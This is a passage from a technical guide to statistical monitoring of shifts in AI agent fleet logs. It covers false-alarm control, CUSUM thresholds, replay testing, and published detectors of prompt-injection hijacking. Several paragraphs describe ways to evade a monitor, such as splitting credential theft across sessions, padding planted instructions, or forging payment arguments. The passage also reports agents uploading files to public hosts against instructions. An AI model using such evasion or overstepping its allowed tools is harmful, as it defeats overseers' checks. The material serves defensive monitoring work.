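| Occurrences in 11 days | Triples with at least that many | 0.05 divided by that number | Lowest possible p-value |
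|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12,000 | 0.0000042 | 0.00075 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 0.0000063 | 0.000068 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.0000100 | 0.0000062 |

Five occurrences is the lowest cutoff at which the smallest possible p-value is below the level. The monitor therefore tests only the 5,000 triples with five or more occurrences, each at a level of 0.05/5,000, or 0.00001. Bonferroni would have used 0.05/161,700, or 0.00000031, which is 32 times stricter. A triple that occurred five times, all of them today, would raise an alarm with Tarone's correction but not with Bonferroni's. The family-wise guarantee is the same, because the monitor chooses triples only by their total occurrences, not by how many were recent.

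Finding the right minimum requires counting how many combinations occur at least k times, for various k. *Identifying Higher-order Combinations of Binary Features* (2014) explains that programs for mining frequent combinations already solve this problem. LAMP, a method by Terada and colleagues, uses such a program to apply Tarone's correction to combinations of any size. *Redesigning pattern mining algorithms for supercomputers* (2015) states that LAMP also corrects for the number of *closed* sets instead of all sets. A closed set represents all the combinations that occur in exactly the same sessions, since these have the same p-value.

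*Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling* (2024) argues that LAMP treats every remaining pattern as a separate hypothesis, which makes real effects harder to detect. Permutation testing accounts for the overlap between patterns. For a fleet, the program would shuffle the labels "recent" and "earlier" among the sessions, find the lowest p-value of any combination, and repeat this thousands of times. It would then set the alarm level so that only 5% of these lowest p-values fall below it. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) notes that an earlier program of this type repeated its search about 10,000 times. If one customer's script starts many similar sessions, the shuffle should move them together, or the alarm level will be too lenient.

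Tarone's correction excludes the lockout pair, which occurred three times after never occurring before, and this is a drawback for safety. A longer history helps, because with 100 earlier days the lowest possible p-value for three occurrences is about one in a million. Until enough history has accumulated, the short list of dangerous combinations has to cover such pairs.

### Limiting the share of false alarms

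An operator who expects several real shifts may accept a few false alarms among them. The *false discovery rate* is the average share of alarms that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no alarms. Using a fixed significance level for each test doesn't control this rate. *SAFFRON* (Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company that runs 1,000 tests at a level of 0.05 and gets 80 positive results, 50 of them false.

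The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and raises alarms for the first k combinations. Here are the five lowest of 4,950 invented p-values, with α = 0.1.

| k | p-value | Limit, k × 0.1/4,950 | Below its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000020 | yes |
| 2 | 0.000050 | 0.000040 | no |
| 3 | 0.000060 | 0.000061 | yes |
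| 4 | 0.000070 | 0.000081 | yes |
| 5 | 0.000200 | 0.000101 | no |

If no later value passes, the procedure reports the first four, including the second, even though it is above its own limit. It reports all four because raising an alarm for every p-value up to 0.00007 should produce at most 4,950 × 0.00007 = 0.35 false alarms on average, or 9% of the four reported. Bonferroni with the same α would report only the first.

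Tatti (2009), in *Significance of Episodes Based on Minimal Windows*, generated 200,000 independent random digits and tested 4,872 patterns in them, none of which was real. At a significance level of 0.05, 446 patterns appeared significant, while correct p-values would have produced only about 244 false results. Tatti attributes the excess to estimating the normal frequencies from data, which a monitor with a learned baseline must also do. No patterns appeared significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, but the correction can't be relied on to compensate for larger estimation errors.

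The procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. For arbitrary dependence, *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2016) cites a correction that divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. With 4,950 pairs, this sum is 9.1, and only the first of the four alarms remains.

Applying the procedure afresh every hour also gives less protection than a 10% false discovery rate suggests. When nothing has changed, every alarm is false, so that rate allows up to a 10% chance of a false alarm each hour. This could mean false alarms in 72 of the 720 hours in a 30-day month.

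### Spending and earning an error budget

Online procedures treat the tests as one long sequence. They start with a small error budget, spend some of it on each test and earn more with each alarm. The version of LORD in Ramdas, Yang and colleagues' paper sets the level for test t at

W₀γ(t) + (α − W₀)γ(t − τ₁) + α[γ(t − τ₂) + γ(t − τ₃) + …],

where W₀ is the starting budget, τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the numbers of the tests that raised alarms, and γ is a decreasing sequence that adds up to 1. Terms for alarms that have not happened yet are left at zero. This example uses α = 0.1, W₀ = 0.05 and γ(j) = 1/(j(j + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on.

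| Test | p-value | Level | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.0250 | no |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.0083 | no |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0042 | yes |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.0275 | no |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.0100 | yes |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.0554 | yes |

The level falls until the third test raises an alarm. The fourth level is then 0.05/20 from the starting budget plus 0.05/2 from that alarm. The six levels add up to 0.13, an upper estimate of the number of false alarms so far. Dividing this by the three alarms gives about 4%, well below 10%. If the p-values are independent, LORD keeps the false discovery rate at or below α at every point in the sequence.

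Tests 2 and 6 have the same p-value, but only test 6 raises an alarm, because earlier alarms made the significance level more lenient. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues call this *piggybacking*. After a period with many real shifts, the accumulated budget can lead to a run of false alarms.

The opposite problem, *alpha-death*, is more likely in a quiet fleet. With the paper's default sequence, which decreases more slowly than the one above, a month of hourly tests without an alarm lowers the test level to about 3 in ten billion. The credentials pair would then have to appear in 17 sessions within 24 hours to raise an alarm. If it averaged 8 sessions a day, that would happen in 0.4% of 24-hour periods.

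SAFFRON deducts from its error budget only for tests with p-values above a cut-off, usually 1/2, but it deducts more for each of those tests. Real shifts tend to have low p-values, so testing them usually uses none of the budget. But Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, point out that SAFFRON typically improves on LORD only when more than half of the tests concern real effects. In a fleet, far fewer than half of the tested combinations will have shifted.

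Rebjock and colleagues prevent alpha-death by making the procedure's memory of past tests decay gradually, so that the level never falls below a fixed minimum. This minimum is α times a smoothing constant times the share of memory lost with each test. Their simulations used α = 0.1 and a loss of 1% per test. With a smoothing constant of 1, the minimum is 0.001, which brings back the 119 false alarms a day. Limiting them to one a month would require a memory of about 356,000 tests, or three days' worth. As real anomalies became rarer in the simulations, the procedure kept detecting them, but a larger share of its alarms were false.

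LORD's decisions depend on the order of the p-values, but the thousands that arrive together each hour have no natural order. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022), a review, recommends batched versions for this situation.

None of these procedures can guarantee a low false discovery rate if the operator can choose when to act. If nothing ever changes, the first alarm is false, so an operator who always acts on the first alarm has a false discovery rate of 100%. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that every procedure with a finite average run length has this limitation, and proposes limiting the error per unit of expected monitoring time instead. One of its procedures gives each combination an e-detector with the same threshold. For one false alarm a month across 4,950 pairs, that threshold is 148,500, and its logarithm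 is the CUSUM threshold of 11.9. Another procedure limits the false discovery rate per unit of time and needs less evidence per combination when several rise together. If ten pairs rise together, each needs a tenth of the evidence that a single pair would.

### One event, dozens of alarms

Suppose the monitor watches sets of every size, and the six extra credentials sessions a day also have five other actions in common. Every set made up of the credentials pair and none, some or all of those five actions becomes more frequent. There are 2⁵ = 32 such sets, so one event can raise 32 alarms.

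These overlapping alarms also distort the false discovery rate. If LORD is set to a 10% false discovery rate, 32 alarms from one real shift add about 3.2 to the error budget, enough for about three false alarms about unrelated combinations. Only 9% of the 35 alarms would then be false, but so would three of the four events that reviewers see. The operator should therefore let each group of overlapping alarms add to the budget only once.

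The monitor can group alarms and choose what to report in four steps:

1. Put two alarms in the same group if one combination contains the other, or if at least half of the recent sessions behind them are the same.
2. Start with the smallest combination in the group. If one of its actions has also become more common in sessions without the others, check whether that action alone explains the rise.
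3. For each action that could be added, compare the sessions that contain it with those that don't. Add the action only if the sessions without it have not become more common.
4. Set aside all sessions that contain the reported combination and test the rest of the group again. Anything still above its threshold is a separate event.

Here are invented five-day totals for the credentials pair.

| Sessions | Normal | After the shift |
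|---|---|---|
| read credentials but send nothing | 190 | 188 |
| read credentials and send data | 10 | 40 |
| the pair, with a file edit | 6 | 24 |
| the pair, without a file edit | 4 | 16 |
| the pair, with a web page | 1 | 31 |
| the pair, without a web page | 9 | 9 |

Agents are not reading credentials files more often overall, so that action alone doesn't explain why more sessions now combine it with sending data to an outside host. This pair has quadrupled both in sessions with a file edit and in sessions without one, so adding "edit file" doesn't explain the rise either. But all 30 extra sessions opened a web page, and the pair has not become more common in sessions that didn't. The monitor should report the triple "open web page, read credentials file, send data to outside host", so that the reviewer knows to look at the pages those agents visited.

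LAMP's closed sets would not achieve this, because they merge combinations only if these occur in exactly the same sessions, and the nine sessions without a web page keep the pair and the triple separate. The grouping steps are weaker when counts are small, because they split them further. After one day there are only eight sessions to split, so the monitor may have to report the pair first and name the web page later.

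### Repeated looks at the same score

Decayed scores one hour apart have a correlation of 0.99 when c = 1/50,000, so a high score usually triggers several hourly alarms in a row. Suppose the alarm limit is 22 and a chance cluster of sessions pushes the credentials pair's score to 23. Even if the pair doesn't occur again, the score stays above 22 for more than five hours, and the hourly tests raise at least five alarms about that cluster.

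The monitor can suppress repeated alarms by raising one when the score crosses the limit and no more until the score has fallen well below it. Dependence between successive scores also affects the error guarantees, which is harder to fix. Bonferroni remains valid but is stricter than necessary, because it counts each look as a separate test. LORD and SAFFRON can lose their guarantees, since the usual proofs assume independent p-values. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) studies both methods under positive dependence between nearby tests. Rebjock and colleagues handle nearby dependence by delaying the budget earned from an alarm until the dependence has faded. For a score with a five-day memory, the correlation takes about 15 days to fall to 0.05, so the budget would be delayed by about two weeks.

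Rebjock and colleagues found that neither the standard procedures nor their own kept the ordinary false discovery rate close to its target on real server data, where successive p-values were probably dependent. Results were closer to target for their own version of the rate, which gives recent alarms more weight.

A CUSUM avoids the problem because its average run length already accounts for checking after every update. The operator then has to correct only for the 4,950 pairs, not the 118,800 tests a day.

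### Setting thresholds from reviewers' time

Another approach is to match the number of alarms to what reviewers can read. If they can handle ten a day, the operator can lower the thresholds until the monitor produces about ten, or rank the combinations each day and pass on the top ten. If the operator tests daily counts for 4,950 pairs and allows ten false alarms a day, each test can have a false-alarm probability of 0.2%. The credentials pair then needs 8 sessions in a day to raise an alarm, which it reaches on 55% of days after the shift. If the operator allows only one false alarm a month, the pair needs 12 sessions, which it reaches on 11% of days.

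A CUSUM gains less from allowing more false alarms. Allowing ten a day instead of one a month lowers its threshold from 11.9 to 6.2. It then detects a rise to 8 a day in a combination's rate about one day sooner, and a doubling about a week sooner, but reviewers have to read about 300 false alarms a month.

In a simulation by Rebjock and colleagues, fixed thresholds achieved a similar balance between missed anomalies and false alarms to their online procedure. The procedure's advantage was that users could choose in advance what share of alarms could be false, without needing labelled examples.

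A reading budget keeps the workload fixed even if the p-values are wrong, for example because the baseline is poor or sessions arrive in clusters. But a top-ten list has ten entries even on days when nothing has happened, and reviewers who find nothing for weeks may stop reading carefully. On a day with 40 real shifts, at least 30 go unread. With an error guarantee, a day without alerts is informative, provided the guarantee's assumptions hold.

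For most combinations, a CUSUM with an error guarantee is the better choice, because strictness delays its alarms so little. The reviewers' remaining time is better spent on the short list of dangerous combinations. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues' procedures allow for this by giving important tests more lenient levels, though those tests then earn less budget. A simpler way is to split the allowance of one false alarm a month in half. If 20 listed pairs share one half and the other 4,930 share the rest, the CUSUM threshold falls to 7.1 for the listed pairs and rises to 12.6 for the others. A fourfold rise in the credentials pair would then raise an alarm almost a day sooner, while the same rise in a similar unlisted pair would take only a few hours longer to detect.

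The operator can check the false alarm rate by running the monitor on several months of old logs and counting the groups it reports. If a monitor set for one false alarm a month reports 40 a month, and reviewers find no real shifts behind them, the baselines or the assumption that sessions are independent must be wrong. Raising the threshold would reduce the alarms but wouldn't correct that error.

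## Testing a monitor before relying on it

Running a monitor on old logs shows how many alarms it raises, but not how many shifts it misses, because nobody has a complete list of the shifts in those logs. To measure misses, a tester has to insert shifts of known size at known times. The tester also needs to measure how long each shift goes unnoticed, which the usual scores for detectors of single bad sessions leave out.

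### Measures for shifts

The most important measures are the share of shifts caught, the detection delay, the number of harmful sessions before the alarm, the number of false alarms per week, and precision (the share of alarms that are correct).

An alarm should count as catching a shift only if it comes within a time limit and identifies the right combination or one that overlaps it. Without a limit, a monitor that raised alarms at random would eventually get credit for catching every shift. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* counts an alarm as a detection only if it comes within 33 turns of the change. For a fleet of agents, a week is a reasonable limit.

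The average detection delay should include missed shifts. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages the delay only over runs in which the detector caught the change, and reports the number of detections separately. On its own, such an average can make the worse monitor look better. Suppose monitor A catches all ten of ten shifts, each after three days, while monitor B catches the five largest after one day and misses the rest. B's average delay over caught shifts is a third of A's. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) counts a miss as the longest possible delay. With a limit of seven days, this gives B an average of four days, worse than A's three.

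Delay also doesn't measure harm, because a small shift can go unnoticed for much longer than a large one. The table is based on the CUSUM designed to detect a rise from 2 to 8 sessions a day in the credentials pair, and on the assumption that every extra session is harmful.

| New rate | Extra sessions a day | Average delay | Harmful sessions before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a day | 2 | 34 days | 68 |
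| 8 a day | 6 | 2.5 days | 15 |
| 20 a day | 18 | 1 day | 18 |

The smallest rise does the most damage before the alarm sounds. Using the CUSUM designed for a doubling would reduce the 68 sessions to about 24. The alarm doesn't stop the sessions, so Pan and colleagues recommend measuring the time to contain a problem as well as the time to detect it. If an alarm sounds on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday evening, a pair of actions occurring in 8 sessions a day adds another 18 harmful sessions.

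A tester should compare two monitors at the same false alarm rate, since either could react faster by raising more false alarms. *EigenEvent* (2014), which presents a method of the same name for finding disease outbreaks, plots detection time against false alarms per month in an *activity monitoring operating characteristic* (AMOC) curve. Which monitor does better can depend on the range of false alarm rates the curve covers. *EigenEvent* used significance levels between 0.02 and 0.25. *Revisiting Non-Specific Syndromic Surveillance* (Kulessa, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, 2021) included stricter levels and considered only false alarm rates below 5%. In that comparison, EigenEvent took 5.0 days on average to detect outbreaks lasting 14 days, while an older method, WSARE 3.0, took 0.9. A tester should therefore compare monitors at the false alarm rate that reviewers will accept in practice.

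A monitor may raise more alarms about a shift it has already caught. The tester should count these repeats separately, because they are neither new catches nor false alarms but still take time to read.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a fleet has two real shifts a month, and that its monitor catches 90% of shifts and raises 30 false alarms a month. On average, 1.8 of its 31.8 alarms are correct, so its precision is

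1.8 / (1.8 + 30) = 5.7%,

or about 6%. A reviewer has to read about 18 alarms to find one real shift.

The false alarm rate behind this result sounds excellent. Testing 4,950 pairs once a day for 30 days takes 148,500 tests, so 30 false alarms are one in 4,950 tests. Precision is low because real shifts are much rarer still. In general, if π is the prevalence (the share of all cases that are truly bad), r is the share of bad cases caught and f is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, then

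precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Here π is 2/148,500, or about 0.0013%. Catching every shift would raise precision only to 6.3%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 10.7%. Cutting false alarms to one a month would raise it to 64%.

Precision also depends on how often shifts occur. If the fleet had two shifts a year instead of two a month, the monitor with one false alarm a month would have a precision of 13%. A test can therefore produce almost any precision, depending on how many shifts the tester inserts. The tester should measure the share of shifts caught and the number of false alarms, then calculate precision for several plausible numbers of real shifts.

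### A replay test

An operator with six months of logs could run the following test.

1. Keep the sessions in time order. Learn the baselines from the first three months, set the alarm thresholds on the fourth, and test on the last two without changing any setting.
2. Run the monitor on the test period as it is, and record every alarm.
3. Group the combinations by baseline rate, for example around 0.2, 2, 20 and 200 sessions a day, and choose 50 from each group.
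4. Make copies of the test period and insert surges into them. Each surge multiplies one combination's rate by 2, 4 or 10 and lasts an hour or a day.
5. In other copies, insert harmless changes, such as a release or a new customer.
6. Run the monitor on every copy. Count an alarm as a catch only if the run without the surge did not raise it.
7. Report the results separately for each baseline rate, size and duration.

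Thresholds need to be set on data from a separate period, because a tester who adjusts them after seeing the results can choose the setting that makes the monitor look best. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* sets its thresholds using only conversations in which nothing changed. The test also needs a run on unaltered data. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring both with and without a change in the data. A Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms but often made real changes harder to detect, and a test with only one of the two conditions would have shown only one of these effects. In a real log, the unaltered run may also contain genuine shifts, so someone has to investigate its alarms before counting them as false.

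The tester can insert a surge by replacing sessions that lack the combination with copies of real sessions that contain it. A fourfold rise in the credentials pair for one day, from two sessions to eight, needs six replacements. Adding sessions instead would distort the result for common combinations, because the total number of sessions would grow too. For example, "reads a file and edits a file" occurs in 6,000 of 10,000 sessions, and adding 6,000 more sessions that contain it raises its rate only from 60% to 75%. Some surges, such as a doubling of this pair's rate, are impossible with either method because no rate can exceed 100%.

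Results differ too much between groups for an overall average to mean much. The table shows the calculated chance that a one-day surge triggers an alarm. The monitor tests each pair's daily count and is set to allow one false alarm a month across 4,950 pairs.

| Normal sessions a day | Doubling | Fourfold rise | Tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 11% | 98% |
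| 20 | 34% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 200 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The average of the twelve values is 54%, but a tester who inserted most surges into common pairs could report over 90% for the same monitor. The table assumes independent sessions, so results on real logs will probably be worse.

Surges lasting an hour are even harder to detect. A tenfold rise in the credentials pair for one hour adds 0.75 sessions on average, so nearly half of such surges add no sessions. The tester should count those as misses, since the monitor would also miss real surges of that size.

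To simulate a new customer, the operator can remove one customer's sessions from the first four months of logs and let them return during the test period. To simulate a release, the operator can rename a tool in half of the sessions from a chosen date onward. Alarms about these changes are false alarms because the agents themselves have not changed. The operator should report them separately, since a single renaming could account for nearly all the false alarms and hide how the monitor performs in an ordinary week.

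### What a similar test found in hospital data

Kulessa and colleagues ran the closest published equivalent on two years of records from a German emergency department with about 165 patients a day. They monitored 574 patient characteristics and pairs of characteristics, such as fever together with a fast pulse. They made 100 copies of the records and inserted one outbreak, built from copied records of real patients, into the second year of each. They trained every method on all the earlier days before testing it on each new day.

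Each method's score ranged from 0, for detecting every outbreak immediately, to 1, for detecting none, averaged over false alarm rates below 5%. A simple test on each count, which allowed for more variance than a Poisson distribution, scored 0.216. The best of seven general anomaly detectors scored 0.444, and the best method that used only the total number of patients scored 0.819. A replay for agents should therefore include a simple test on daily counts. A decayed score or a more elaborate method is worth the extra work only if it outperforms that test.

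Kulessa and colleagues' results are less informative about rare combinations. Rare combinations had caused many false alarms in preliminary tests, so when they used a Poisson distribution, they raised any average below one patient a day to one. A monitor with the same rule would treat the firewall pair, which occurs in 0.2 sessions a day, as five times as common as it is. Only 20 of the 100 outbreaks involved combinations that occurred less than once a day, so a method could miss all 20 and still score well.

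Monitoring pairs as well as single characteristics improved the simple test's score from 0.299 to 0.216 (lower is better). On artificial data, adding pairs made detection slightly slower, probably because most of those outbreaks already showed up in a single characteristic and the pairs only added false alarms. Whether pairs help therefore depends partly on which surges the tester inserts.

### What inserted surges leave out

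Copied sessions contain only what agents have done before. If agents find a new way to leak credentials, they may use tools that the monitor's mapping assigns to "other", or a helper script whose actions the log omits. A test with copied sessions would miss both problems, because the log recorded both actions in each copied session correctly.

Inserted surges also tend to start abruptly and involve unrelated customers, whereas real ones may build up over weeks or come from a single script. The tester can imitate these real surges by inserting some gradually and copying others from a single customer.

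Attackers are harder to imitate because they can adapt to the monitor. One session could read credentials and save them in a harmless-looking file, and another could send the file out. Neither session contains both actions, so the count for that pair doesn't change. A replay that inserts only complete pairs would not reveal this weakness.

The design of the inserted change can determine which monitor performs better. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) simulated AI agents whose decisions first shifted among harmless categories and only later towards a prohibited one. A monitor of the whole mix of decisions gave a median warning of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for a monitor of the prohibited category alone. But the single-category monitor had nothing to detect during the first phase. According to the paper, the result applies only when harmless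 behaviour changes first. If the prohibited action had become more common first, the single-category monitor might have been just as fast.

A live exercise can cover some of these gaps. The operator creates a file of worthless credentials and has a few agents read it and send it to a server the operator owns. Unlike a replay, this checks the logger, the action types and the route by which an alarm reaches a person. That route is easy to neglect. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* concludes that, after three decades of work, outbreak detection algorithms have had limited practical impact, partly because of false alarms and partly because the way systems present alarms doesn't match what users need.

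### The nearest published tests on agent logs

No published study appears to have tested a decayed-count monitor on combinations of actions across agent sessions. The nine anomaly detectors in Wang and colleagues' survey all judge single runs. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (Darbari, Salavati and colleagues, 2026) says there is not yet a public task for finding patterns in agent logs when the set of tools changes during deployment. It proposes benchmarks with planted patterns, new tools and hidden malicious instructions, but reports no results from one.

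The closest test is in *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026), which tracked a "frustration" score for coding agents within single runs. The score rises when actions go wrong and decays with a half-life of 150 seconds, and an alarm sounds while it is at least 0.7. Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs with different gaps between actions. With gaps of one second or less, the score reached 0.7 in every run and never fell below it again. It reached 0.7 in only one run with 60-second gaps, and in none with gaps of 150 seconds or more. A simpler score based only on errors behaved similarly, but a CUSUM (cumulative sum) updated once per action raised the same alarms at every gap.

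A fleet-wide score that decays per hour has the same weakness, because it rises and falls with traffic. If traffic doubles, the credentials pair's score exceeds the alarm limit of 18.9 even when the pair's rate is normal. A fourfold rise in that rate would leave the score far below the limit if traffic fell to a fifth of its usual level. A replay at half and double the usual traffic would reveal this.

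Modgil discovered the effect while checking an earlier study, whose software had set the time between all actions to zero, so nothing had decayed. A replay can fail in the same way if it processes months of logs in minutes and uses the computer's clock instead of the logged times. A tester can check for this by inserting one occurrence and confirming that its weight halves after one half-life.

Modgil also tried alarms that sound only when the score first crosses the limit. These sounded at most three times per run, but they didn't match the moments when people thought someone should interrupt the agent. In an earlier study, three trained annotators agreed on those moments only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Inserted surges avoid this problem because the tester knows exactly when each one starts.

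### Detectors of hijacked agents when attacks are rare

The evidence is better for detectors that judge single sessions. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that read the record of a finished session and decide whether instructions planted in a tool's output took control of the agent. They first audited eleven published evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Six included no test on a second benchmark, and only one considered attackers who adapt to the detector.

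Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on two benchmarks, AgentDrift and AgentDojo. AgentDrift contains 12,536 artificial sessions in five areas of work, such as banking and coding. They used recorded runs of five models from AgentDojo, with 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 runs without an attack. They trained several simple detectors and tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor in which a language model judges whether each action serves the user's request.

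One detector used the tools called in a session and ten measures of behaviour, such as session length. Its AUROC was 0.879, meaning that it ranked a random attacked session above a random harmless one 87.9% of the time. With an alarm threshold set on the training data, it caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions are attacked, then in 1,000 sessions the detector catches about 15 of the 20 attacks and raises about 188 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is therefore about 7.6%. In the test set, where half of the sessions were attacks, the same threshold gives a precision of about 80%. AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

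The detector's precision also depended on the type of harmless session. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of *hard negatives*, which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.117 when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 when they were all hard negatives.

Both results apply to shifts. Real shifts make up far less than 2% of a monitor's tests, so the base-rate problem is more severe. Harmless changes, such as releases and new customers, are the equivalent of hard negatives. A replay that leaves them out would overstate the monitor's precision on a fleet that changes every week.

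A detector that read the full text of each session had an AUROC of 0.999 and raised no false alarms on AgentDrift's test set, but it had largely learned how the benchmark's data was generated. For example, the token "2026" occurred in 74.2% of harmless training sessions and 4.6% of attacked ones. If any part of a monitor learns from text, a replay should be checked for the same problem, because the monitor could easily recognise copied sessions by their old dates or repeated identifiers.

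Attackers can also control some of the cues a detector uses. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted instructions, the share of attacks caught by the first detector fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. They did not check whether the longer instructions would still hijack an agent. A monitor that counts combinations of actions doesn't use text length, but attackers could exploit its rule that both actions must occur in the same session.

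### New tools

Abbasi and colleagues define *tool coverage* as the share of tool calls in the test that use a tool also seen in training. They lowered it by hiding tool names in the test sessions. The false alarm columns in the table give the share of harmless sessions flagged at a fixed threshold.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, none known | False alarms, all known | False alarms, none known |
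|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Behaviour and tool sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The most detailed detector performed best when all tools were known and worst when none were. The ranking reversed when about half of the tool calls involved unknown tools. The main cause was that the training data contained no unknown tools, so the detectors responded to them arbitrarily. Hiding a fifth of the tool names during training largely solved this for the sequence detector, which then had an AUROC of 0.943 with all tools known and 0.794 with none known. The reversal may be less common in practice, since a similar test on AgentDojo's recorded runs did not reproduce it consistently.

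A monitor based on counts has no trained weights, so its rankings can't reverse for this reason. But a new tool has no baseline, and a baseline learned before half of the tools changed is a poor guide to the rest. A replay should therefore report tool coverage for its test period and include at least one period when many tools are new. If coverage is 100%, the replay hasn't tested how the monitor handles new tools.

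Splitting sessions at random between training and testing can hide the same weakness. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained a detector on tool names and other simple features. Its AUROC was 0.898 when training and testing shared tasks and 0.640 when they did not, probably because the detector had learned which tools each task uses. Abbasi and colleagues saw little loss from new tasks in AgentDrift, where all tasks in one area share the same tools. Keeping a replay in time order prevents the monitor from learning from later sessions, but some customers and tasks will still appear in both periods, so holding out all of a customer's sessions is a stricter test.

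### A new benchmark or a new fleet

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift could identify hijacked sessions in AgentDojo. Their AUROCs were between 0.473 and 0.520, no better than guessing. The same types of detector reached 0.741 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the AgentDojo sessions did contain signs of an attack that a detector could learn. Abbasi and colleagues can't say which difference between the benchmarks caused the failure, because the tools, the attacks and the definition of a successful attack all differed.

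AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, did much better, with an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. That score may be slightly optimistic, because Meta had already evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo. Even so, when AlignmentCheck ran on the openly available Llama model, its own decision rule flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 9.6% of the sessions it flagged would be attacks.

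In shift detection, the failure to transfer between fleets matters most for a monitor's settings. An operator who copies alarm thresholds from another fleet has no reason to expect the same number of false alarms or the same delay in detecting a shift.

A monitor whose threshold has been adjusted to give an acceptable number of alarms needs another replay with inserted surges, because it can still miss most shifts. Abbasi and colleagues adjusted thresholds using 200 unlabelled sessions from a new area of work. False alarms fell for the detector based on behaviour and tool counts, but the sequence detector then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks at a 2% attack rate.

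Test results also go out of date within one fleet. Pan and colleagues advise documenting every change to a model, prompt or tool and retesting whatever it affects. An operator can automate the replay and run it after each release, using the most recent months of logs. A monitor that caught 90% of fourfold surges in the spring might catch only 60% after a summer release, even if the number of false alarms stays the same.

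## Whether a surge is evidence of a safety problem

A replay with inserted surges can show that a monitor notices when a combination becomes more common. It can't show that real surges have anything to do with harm, because the tester decides which inserted sessions count as harmful. The argument for using combination counts as a safety measure has four premises:

1. Harmful behaviour shows in the actions that the log records.
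2. It recurs across sessions.
3. Its rate differs from a baseline.
4. Reviewers can separate it from harmless changes at a cost they can bear.

A monitor can detect only behaviour that meets all of the first three conditions. If each condition held for 80% of harmful behaviours, independently of the others, the monitor could detect at most 51% of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### Harm that shows in logged actions

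Agents act through tools, so a hijacked agent tends to use different tools from one doing its job. Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple detector only on how often each session called each tool. Its AUROC on AgentDrift was 0.777, so tool counts carry information about attacks even without text, at least in artificial sessions. System calls can show more than tool counts. Bühler and colleagues applied fixed rules to them, such as an alert when a program reads a private key, and flagged four of five categories of attack with no false alarms in 50 runs.

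A call can be harmful because of its arguments, such as the account number in a payment, even if the action type is unchanged. Suppose agents read an e-mail and pay an invoice in 300 sessions a day. If forged e-mails lead them to send 20 of those payments to a thief, the log still shows 300 sessions with "read e-mail" and "send payment", so no count changes.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) replaced the arguments of a tool call with wrong but valid ones in 374 cases, to test for a similar weakness in a monitor that reacts to tool errors. The altered calls ran normally, so the monitor raised an alarm about as often in these cases (3.2%) as in the same tasks without the change (3.5%). A monitor that counts action types would have the same difficulty, because changing a call's arguments doesn't change its type.

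If someone can name a dangerous argument in advance, the operator can build it into the action types, for example by separating "send payment to a new account" from other payments. This doesn't help when an agent writes a security hole into a program, because the log shows an edited file, as it does in thousands of harmless sessions. The premise is therefore much more reliable for harm that requires an unusual action than for harm in the content of a common one.

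### Harm that recurs

Sessions in a fleet usually share a model and a system prompt, so if an agent takes a shortcut in one session, it may take the same shortcut in others. Two of the cases that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 fit this pattern. In one, described earlier, an agent uploaded a file to a paste service, which gave it a link to cite. In the other, as Bühler and colleagues recount, several agents were building a spreadsheet together under instructions to use only local files. A fault kept them from reading each other's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service. The tasks and reasons differed, but in both cases the agents combined the same two actions, reading a local file and uploading it to a public host.

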